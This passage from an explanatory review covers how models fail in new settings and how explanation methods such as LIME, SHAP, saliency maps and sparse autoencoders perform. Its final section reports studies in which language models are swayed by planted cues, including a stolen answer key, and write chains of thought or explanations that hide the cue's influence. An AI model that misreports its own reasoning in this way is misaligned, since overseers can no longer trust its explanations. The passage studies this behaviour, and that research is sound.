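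The systems with the highest AUCs were the ones where half the patients left within about five hours. Many of these patients, like the one with the sprained ankle, were probably easy to rule out, which would raise the AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found direct evidence of this effect. They ran a locally trained copy of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing clinicians its scores. Its AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but in 68% of those the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

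Dutta and colleagues also tested the model against three standard definitions of sepsis. Its AUC was 0.89 with the definition it was trained on, 0.94 with the one the US government uses to judge hospitals' care, and 0.85 with the one the government uses for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, so two hospitals could report AUCs 0.09 apart only because they defined sepsis differently.

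Version 2 depends less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did. Dutta and colleagues tested it using the definition it was trained on. Its AUC did not fall when they excluded scores generated after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after a lactate order. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

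### A model that transferred well

Some sepsis models don't need retraining at each hospital. Sepsis Watch is a neural network that learned from patients at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. These hospitals served a different community, and the visits took place during a pandemic. The model's AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.882 on held-out patients at Duke and 0.943 on later Duke patients.

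The test may have been easy. It covered only emergency departments, where many patients are not seriously ill, and the researchers applied Duke's definition of sepsis in Ohio. The highest AUC came from a small standalone department, where precision was lowest. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, 16% of alerts there were correct, compared with 24% at the largest department. Most of the researchers also worked at Duke, where the model came from. Even so, the model's AUC was above 0.9 in four new places, so it had clearly learned patterns that were not specific to one hospital.

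### From Asia to Nigeria

Models often come from data-rich countries, and clinics elsewhere may have few records to check them against. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. Researchers trained a model on Asian datasets to identify high-risk pregnancies from measurements such as age, blood pressure, heart rate and blood glucose. They then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

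The model's AUC fell from 0.964 on the Asian data to 0.865 in Nigeria. It still ranked women by risk fairly well, but the drop in AUC understates the consequences for patients. With the alert set to clear 80% of the women who are not at high risk, the model missed about 4 in every 100 high-risk women in the Asian data and 25 in every 100 in Nigeria. Its stated risks also became less reliable, differing from the true rates by an average of 23 percentage points in Nigeria, up from 4.5 in the Asian data.

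The model did worst on the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUC for them was 0.58, and it wrongly flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. A model could make this mistake if, for example, the Asian clinics had measured glucose before breakfast and the Nigerian ones after a meal. But the group is small, and the model's true AUC for it could plausibly be from 0.43 to 0.73.

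The source of the training data mattered too. Models trained on one public collection had an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, compared with 0.816 for models trained on another. Logistic regression kept more of its performance than the complicated combination of models the researchers started with.

### Soap in Nepal

Household objects vary between countries. De Vries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested commercial image-recognition services on photographs of everyday items from homes around the world, using data on each household's country and income. The services were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso, and they did worst on items from the poorest households. They labelled a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal as food.

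Some items looked different in poorer homes, and others appeared in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. Both are changes in P(X), the distribution of inputs, because the services had been trained mostly on photographs taken in Europe and North America.

Better models do not necessarily perform more evenly across regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 100 models on household photographs from different regions. Accuracy differed between regions by 7 to 20 percentage points, even for models trained on very large collections of internet images. Models with higher scores on the usual tests often had larger differences between regions.

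On another task, general models handled new places much better than a specialised one. Truong, Lau and Qi (2025), in *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, hid part of a recorded journey and asked models to reconstruct it. They scored each reconstruction out of 100 for how closely it matched the real route, counting points within 10 metres as matches. TrajFM, a network pretrained on journeys in two Chinese cities, scored 15 in regions absent from its training data, even after further training on journeys from other parts of the world. It sometimes placed the route in the wrong region. Drawing a straight line scored 45, GPT-4.1 63 and Google Maps 65.

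This is partly because the language models had an advantage, since each question described the local roads and they did not have to know the area already. But Truong and colleagues found that the models' accuracy, too, varied systematically by region.

### Missiles from another angle

A new setting can simply be a different sensor viewing targets from a different angle. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was about 25% but its confidence was 90%.

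The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so the test doesn't show how much the change in angle alone reduced accuracy. Simpson's brief account is the only public evidence. He blamed the training data and was more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy.

A program can be confident about an unfamiliar picture because it calculates its confidence from the same features as its answer. If it adds up points, as the readable pneumonia model did, a total of 2.2 means 90% confidence, whether the points come from the shape of a missile seen from the side or from a missile-like shadow seen from above. The 90% may have been accurate for pictures like those in training, but the calculation doesn't lower it when the pictures change.

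More pictures from other angles would help. A company that builds driverless cars can get them by sending out more cars with cameras, but an army can't easily photograph a rival's missiles.

### Which country does a language model assume?

People who ask a chatbot for the emergency phone number rarely name a country, so the model has to assume one, much as it assumes a year. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) studied this assumption with 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends or who the first president was. Annotators translated each question into 12 languages without hinting at a place, and recorded the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. The researchers then asked 32 models the questions.

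To measure how far models default to the United States, they looked at the 11 languages other than English. An American answer is sometimes also the right local one. Indonesia's drinking age is 21, for instance, as in the United States. The researchers therefore subtracted this overlap:

US default = share of replies that include the American answer − share expected from overlap

On average, models gave the American answer in 50% of replies, 24 percentage points more than the 26% that overlap would account for. This excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

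Most of these replies were at least partly correct. In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unnecessarily. In another 8.7%, it gave an answer that was valid in the United States and in some countries that use the question's language, but not in others. For example, a model that gives the emergency number as "911" in Spanish is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112. In 6.5%, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American constitution.

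Training models to follow instructions strengthened their default toward American answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute this to the models trying to be helpful by listing answers for several countries, where the added country is usually the United States. The same tendency led models to treat countries that share a language somewhat more equally.

Models favoured some countries over others in both Spanish and English. A country's score is its share of the models' answers divided by its share of the correct answers in the dataset, so 1 means equal treatment. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. In English, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa scored below 1.

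A country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher on average. The number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between countries on this scale, so other factors matter too, and Western countries such as Spain and France did well. It is reasonable to guess that a user comes from a large country, but favouring large countries serves users in Honduras worse than users in Mexico.

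When the researchers named the country in the prompt, some models still defaulted to American answers. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes.

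## Can explanation methods reveal that a decision rests on the wrong thing?

External validation can show that a model fails somewhere new, but only after someone has collected data there. The pneumonia team caught the asthma rule earlier because they could read it. When nobody can read a model, developers turn to explanation methods. Most of these use feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. If a filter blocks an email because of the name of the sender's server, that name should get a high score, and a person can then see the mistake.

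### A husky in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME. It explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on similar inputs. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. A program divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies with different patches greyed out and records the opaque model's output for each copy.
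3. It looks for a weighted sum of the patches that matches those outputs, and it gives more importance to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It displays the few patches with the largest weights.

With f for the opaque model, g for the weighted sum and π for how close a copy is to the original, the program tries to make this total small:

π(copy 1) × [f(copy 1) − g(copy 1)]² + π(copy 2) × [f(copy 2) − g(copy 2)]² + …

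For text, the program deletes words instead of greying out patches.

To test whether LIME helps people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow behind it. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled any animal a wolf if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two wrong ones were for pictures of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

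LIME also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had not planted. A classifier that sorted online posts into atheism and Christianity was 94% accurate on a held-out test, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects. People with no expertise in machine learning improved it considerably in about 11 minutes by marking words for deletion.

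These are favourable cases, because anyone can see snow or read the word "Posting" and realise that neither is a sound basis for the answer.

### Dividing the credit between features

LIME's scores depend on somewhat arbitrary choices, such as how to measure closeness. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which instead uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The program reveals a case's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the average prediction. A feature's score is the average of the changes it causes across every possible order of revealing the features.

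Here is an example with invented numbers. A network predicts pneumonia from two features: whether an X-ray came from hospital A, and whether it shows a cloudy patch. The average prediction is 10% for all patients, 30% for patients at hospital A, 20% for patients with a cloudy patch, and 60% for patients with both. For a patient with both:

| Order | Points added by the hospital | Points added by the patch |
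|---|---|---|
| Hospital first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Patch first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The scores add up to 50 points, the difference between this patient's 60% and the average of 10%. A doctor can also see from them that the hospital counted for more than the lung.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if a change to the model makes that feature matter more.

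The scores also depend on which patients' data are used to calculate the averages. Suppose hospital A uses only its own patients. The starting average is then 30%, and revealing the hospital doesn't change it because every patient comes from there. The hospital scores 0 and the patch scores 30. The explanation no longer shows the shortcut, even though the model is the same.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computing. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so programs estimate the values from samples. A common simplification treats the features as independent, which can mean running the model on combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man.

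### Heatmaps that ignore the model

Developers often use heatmaps, also called saliency maps, to explain decisions about images. The simplest kind colours each pixel according to its gradient, which is how fast the model's score for an answer would change if that pixel changed slightly. If the score were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two pixels, their gradients would be 3 and 0.5. Grad-CAM instead calculates gradients for the features in a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

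A heatmap can look sensible even when it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back. The randomised network could no longer recognise anything, so an explanation that depended on what the trained network had learned should have changed.

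Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. The maps from Guided Backprop, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a mixed result. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

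Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Even so, Guided Backprop highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned its shape. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. On a chest X-ray, such a map might trace the ribs and the heart, and a doctor could mistake that for evidence that the network had used them.

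### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

A method that passes the randomisation test may still fail to reveal a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts. In one experiment they trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of children's hands, and put a hospital tag on every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag if it moved more than 85% of these images to the pre-puberty group. For networks they counted as sound, the figure was under 10%.

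When the test images included the tag, the faulty networks' heatmaps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the sound networks' heatmaps highlighted the tag too, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. In a similar experiment on dog breeds, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task.

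The researchers also blurred the backgrounds of some images to give the model a shortcut. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the shortcut, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. The paper concludes that heatmaps would not alert that person. Its figures are less clear, because for three of the four methods the faulty and sound networks' maps differed substantially on such images, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. But a hospital that buys one network has no sound copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, but it also compares models that have a shortcut with models that don't, which the hospital couldn't do.

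Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before, and some received a warning that the classifier might use a shortcut. This table gives the median answers.

| What people saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
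|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a model depends on an idea, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with examples. They led people to reject the faulty model, but only after a warning. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model but not opposed to it.

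The students in the husky study did much better, perhaps because their task was easier. Both mistakes they saw involved snow, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart.

A shortcut that always appears in the same place is also easier to find. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which every training image of a car had a small white square in the top-left corner. On new images with the square, the hottest point of the map was on the square 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the hottest point was still in that corner 56% of the time for plain gradients and 92% for Grad-CAM, and a hot spot in an empty corner is reason to suspect a shortcut.

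Many real shortcuts appear in different places in different images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by combining heatmaps with maps of the objects in each image and summarising the results over many images. In its tests, this revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images.

### Where a model looks and what it uses

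Rudin points out that even an accurate heatmap leaves out what the network does with the part it highlights. She adds that seeing only the heatmap for the correct answer may mislead people into thinking that both the explanation and the model are better than they are.

A heatmap that highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray doesn't show whether the network is responding to diseased tissue or to the sharpness of the image there. Several known shortcuts affect the whole image, including the strength of an MRI scanner's magnet and the traces left by resizing a file, so highlighting a region can't identify them. LIME has the same limitation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why.

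This may be one reason why heatmaps don't help people much in predicting what a network will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people learned from heatmaps about some of the features a network was sensitive to, but got very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

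To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change one property of the input and leave the rest alone, for example by sharpening an X-ray without altering the disease. DeGrave's team did something similar by swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, but they first had to think of testing the markers.

### Proposing shortcuts automatically

Language models can now suggest what to test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used them to find shortcuts in text classifiers. They mainly tested classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Such a classifier can often guess the answer from a single word. For example, the odds of a contradiction in the training data are 2.86 times higher when "never" appears.

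UNMASK has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that can check any text for the pattern.
2. A program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
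4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and another checks the rewriting. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for the label falls.

For example, "The shop opens daily" contradicts both "The shop never opens" and "The shop is permanently closed". If the classifier becomes much less confident of the contradiction after "is permanently closed" replaces "never opens", it was relying on "never".

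UNMASK selected ten patterns. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. A strong pattern in the data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it.

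Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive. Words such as "terrible" are legitimate evidence for this task, so rewording a review without changing its opinion should make little difference to the classification. UNMASK tested 13 patterns in two datasets and correctly reported none as a shortcut.

On a third task, detecting toxic comments, UNMASK's patterns picked out six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled, without using those labels. It missed "male" and "female". Using UNMASK's patterns to rebalance the data and then retraining BERT's last layer raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 59.0% to 71.8%.

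UNMASK finds only patterns that can be written in a line of code, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. Rewriting a sentence can also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effects may be too large. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 still had the right label.

### Naming the sounds a classifier uses

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) applied a similar idea to sound. They trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. To explain a decision, their program silenced different tenth-of-a-second segments, much as LIME greys out patches of an image, and kept only the segments that most affected the decision. Six audio models described in words what remained. A language model then looked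 for descriptions that recurred across 30 clips, and the program kept those that at least three of the six audio models had produced.

The scores below average the share of target clips that a classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected.

| Target | Companion in training | Score with companion | Score without it | Description of the companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
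| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

Four of the classifiers did significantly worse without the companion sound, so they had probably learned to use it. The program clearly named three of these shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to identify it. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the program correctly didn't mention one.

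The audio models made some mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion and a small dog as sneezing. People also have to decide which descriptions indicate a problem. The descriptions for an applause classifier trained without laughter included "crowd noise", because most of the clips contained crowds. That classifier might work well in a theatre but miss one person clapping at home.

### Tracing a decision to the training images

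Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the parts of the training images that most influenced a decision, because highlighting part of a new image doesn't explain where the network learned to use that part.

One explanation method compares a new image with each training image. A training image gets a high score if learning from it would shift the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as learning from the new image. The method then calculates how much each pixel of the training image affects that score and shows the result as a heatmap. For example, one training photograph contained both a person and a dog. Its heatmap highlighted the person when the network classified a new picture of a person, and the dog when the new picture showed a dog.

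A small model illustrates the principle. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example except one. If x₁ is zero in a new case, the model's prediction depends entirely on the value of x₂ in that one example, so someone who finds an error in the prediction knows which record to check.

Bacha and George report that their method found training images that caused mistakes. They report that it also found shortcuts, based on small patches, that ordinary attribution methods had missed. Their evidence comes from two case studies, which are weaker evidence than a trial with users who don't know what to look for. The method also requires the training images, which a hospital that buys a finished model may not have.

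### Features inside a language model

Other researchers look at what a network calculates between its input and its output. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of more meaningful parts:

activations ≈ b + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ

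Each f is a feature, a fixed pattern of activations, and each c is the amount of that feature in the current text. There are more features than activations, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so most of the c's are zero. Researchers label a feature by reading texts in which its c is large. One feature might respond to legal terms and another to the word "your".

In principle, people can use such features to remove a shortcut. Marks and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024 called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Suppose a classifier learns to identify people's jobs from biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. With SHIFT, someone looks through the features, finds the ones related to gender, and sets them to zero.

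Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an automated version in which a program chose 20 gender-related features to delete. They scored it with this formula:

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy with the shortcut) / (accuracy after balanced training − accuracy with the shortcut)

A score of 1 would mean that deleting the features worked as well as training on balanced data. The best scores for four pairs of jobs were between 0.013 and 0.066. If the shortcut had lowered accuracy from 90% to 60%, a score of 0.066 would mean that deleting the features raised it to only 62%. The test used a very small language model and no human judgement, so it is weak evidence of how well SHIFT works when a person chooses the features.

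Autoencoders are also unstable. Training one again on the same activations can produce different features. Gadgil and colleagues measured how closely each feature of a large autoencoter matched its nearest counterpart from another training run. For the language model Gemma 2-2B, the average match was 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Combining eight smaller autoencoders raised this to about 0.6.

An autoencoder can have its own dataset bias, because it learns from a language model's activations on a particular set of texts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that researchers had identified in chat conversations as controlling when a model refuses a request. The feature did not work the same way on ordinary web text.

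Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary dataset in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If part of a network responds to male doctors, nobody can tell from that dataset whether that part represents "doctor" or "man". An auditor who chose the wrong label might accuse the model of a bias it doesn't have, or miss one it does have. To find out which label is right, the auditor would need texts about female doctors or men with other jobs.

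A feature can also be useful without being part of how the model normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the example of an experiment that changed a model's answer by activating a route the model had not been using, so the edit did not show how the model had reached its original answer. The survey also reports that, in several tests, features from language models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models, a result like the 2018 one for heatmaps.

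### Explanations that go out of date

As with the networks trained on yearbook portraits, an explanation of one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used card transaction records to measure how well old explanations fit newer models. The model was an isolation forest, which flags transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Each explanation ranked the features that contributed most to a transaction's score.

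Ozechi trained the first model on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four later periods. For each period, he compared the first model's explanations with those of a model retrained on all the data up to that point. He replaced each explanation's five top-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the retrained model's score changed. A larger change meant that those features mattered more to the retrained model.

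Replacing the features listed in the old explanations had only 72% to 77% as much effect as replacing those listed in the new ones. It still had about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing five features chosen at random.

The gap already existed in the first period and did not grow, so it may come mostly from retraining rather than drift. In either case, someone who uses an old explanation to justify a new model's decision may name the wrong features. Ozechi recommends producing new explanations after every update. He studied only one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method, so the gap could be much larger or smaller for a neural network that reads X-rays.

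## Can a language model give the real reasons for its decision?

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which is easier than experimenting on the model or looking inside it, as the methods described so far require. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. But a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next, and it has learned from many examples of people explaining things. Its explanation may therefore describe how a person would have reached the answer rather than how the model did.

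*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

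A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it as input when it produces the answer. On a hard problem, the model may need it to reach the answer. But the answer can also depend on things the chain of thought leaves out.

### The cue test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on a new question, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought justified the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

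Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger version with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers the same question again with an added cue that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. If its answer changes to that option, the cue counts as having influenced it.
4. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

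With six kinds of cue, this took 41,832 runs. The five cues that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the time. The sixth, which moved the wrong option to first place, rarely changed it. Young had two judges assess each case. One, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other searched for telltale phrases and referred the case to a panel of three models only if it found none.

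| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Sonnet) | Acknowledged (phrases and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
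| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The judges disagreed most about the professor. A model might write that the professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the model's choice depended on the professor's view may not.

With Sonnet as the judge, the models scored from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and larger models were not clearly better. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with Sonnet but first with the other judge, although Young considers the ranking stable across judges. The wording of the cues probably affected the scores too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here but only 39% in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit cues. These percentages are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model.

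In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone using a product that hides the chain of thought would usually not learn that the cue was involved.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reported a much lower rate from a study of 11 models and 9,154 trials. When given an ordinary prompt to think step by step, the models mentioned a misleading hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. GPT-5.2 did so in only 2.0%. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models said they had 99.4% of the time. Mehta concluded that they had deliberately left the hints out.

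Mehta's 20.7% isn't comparable with Young's 69.7%, because it includes trials in which the cue had no effect. For example, in one question about what GDP stands for, a tag marked a wrong option as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly and didn't mention the tag, but the tag hadn't influenced its answer. The 99.4% is also weak evidence of deliberate omission, because the cue was still in the conversation when the follow-up question came, and the model could have found it then.

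Telling models to report hints raised the reporting rate to 100% in Mehta's main experiment, but it has drawbacks. In 220 trials without any hint, the models still appeared to report one 68.2% of the time. Some of these may be counting errors, because Mehta searched for words such as "hint", which also appear in a reply saying there are no hints. In another comparison, accuracy was 43.6% without the instruction and 27.7% with it, though the questions in the two groups were not matched.

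### Deleting a cited reason

The cue test looks for an influence that is missing from the explanation. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the reasons that a model does give affect its answer. They gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. A model's score on a question is:

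number of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / number of cited concepts

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts. Deleting the facial features from the question did not change the answer, but deleting the heart defect did. In all, three of the five deletions changed the answer, giving a score of 0.6.

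Across all the models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts passed this test. Three signs that people might take as reassuring did not go with higher scores:

- **Accuracy.** Correct answers scored 0.212 and incorrect ones 0.398.
- **Consistency.** The more often a model repeated the same answer over ten runs, the lower its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.466).
- **Agreement between models.** Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%.

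Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. Their test can't establish this, partly because a model may change its answer even when nothing has been deleted, and the test had no control for that. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that tests of faithfulness should allow for such variation.

In the study, OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in 73% of repeated runs, so two runs on an identical question would differ at least 27% of the time. The third column of the table below applies this calculation to each model, assuming the deletion runs varied as much as the repeated runs.

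| Model | Same answer when repeated | Expected changes with nothing deleted | Changes after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 96% | at least 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | at least 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92% | at least 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | at least 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | at least 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | at least 27% | 28% |

For OpenBioLLM, chance could explain nearly all the changes. It could also explain why consistent answers scored lower, since a model that rarely changes its answer will rarely change it after a deletion. Wrong answers may score higher for the same reason, if models are less sure of them.

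The test also misses a reason when the other reasons are enough for the same decision. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia when a patient has at least two of three signs: fever, a cough and a cloudy X-ray. If a patient has all three, deleting any one of them leaves the diagnosis unchanged. The doctor's explanation would score zero, although all three signs were real reasons. Easy questions may contain more overlapping evidence, which would lower the scores of correct answers.

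The low overlap between models is also hard to interpret. Lists from different runs of the same model overlapped by only about 3% to 14%, so part of the mismatch between models may come from wording or from which reasons a model happened to list.

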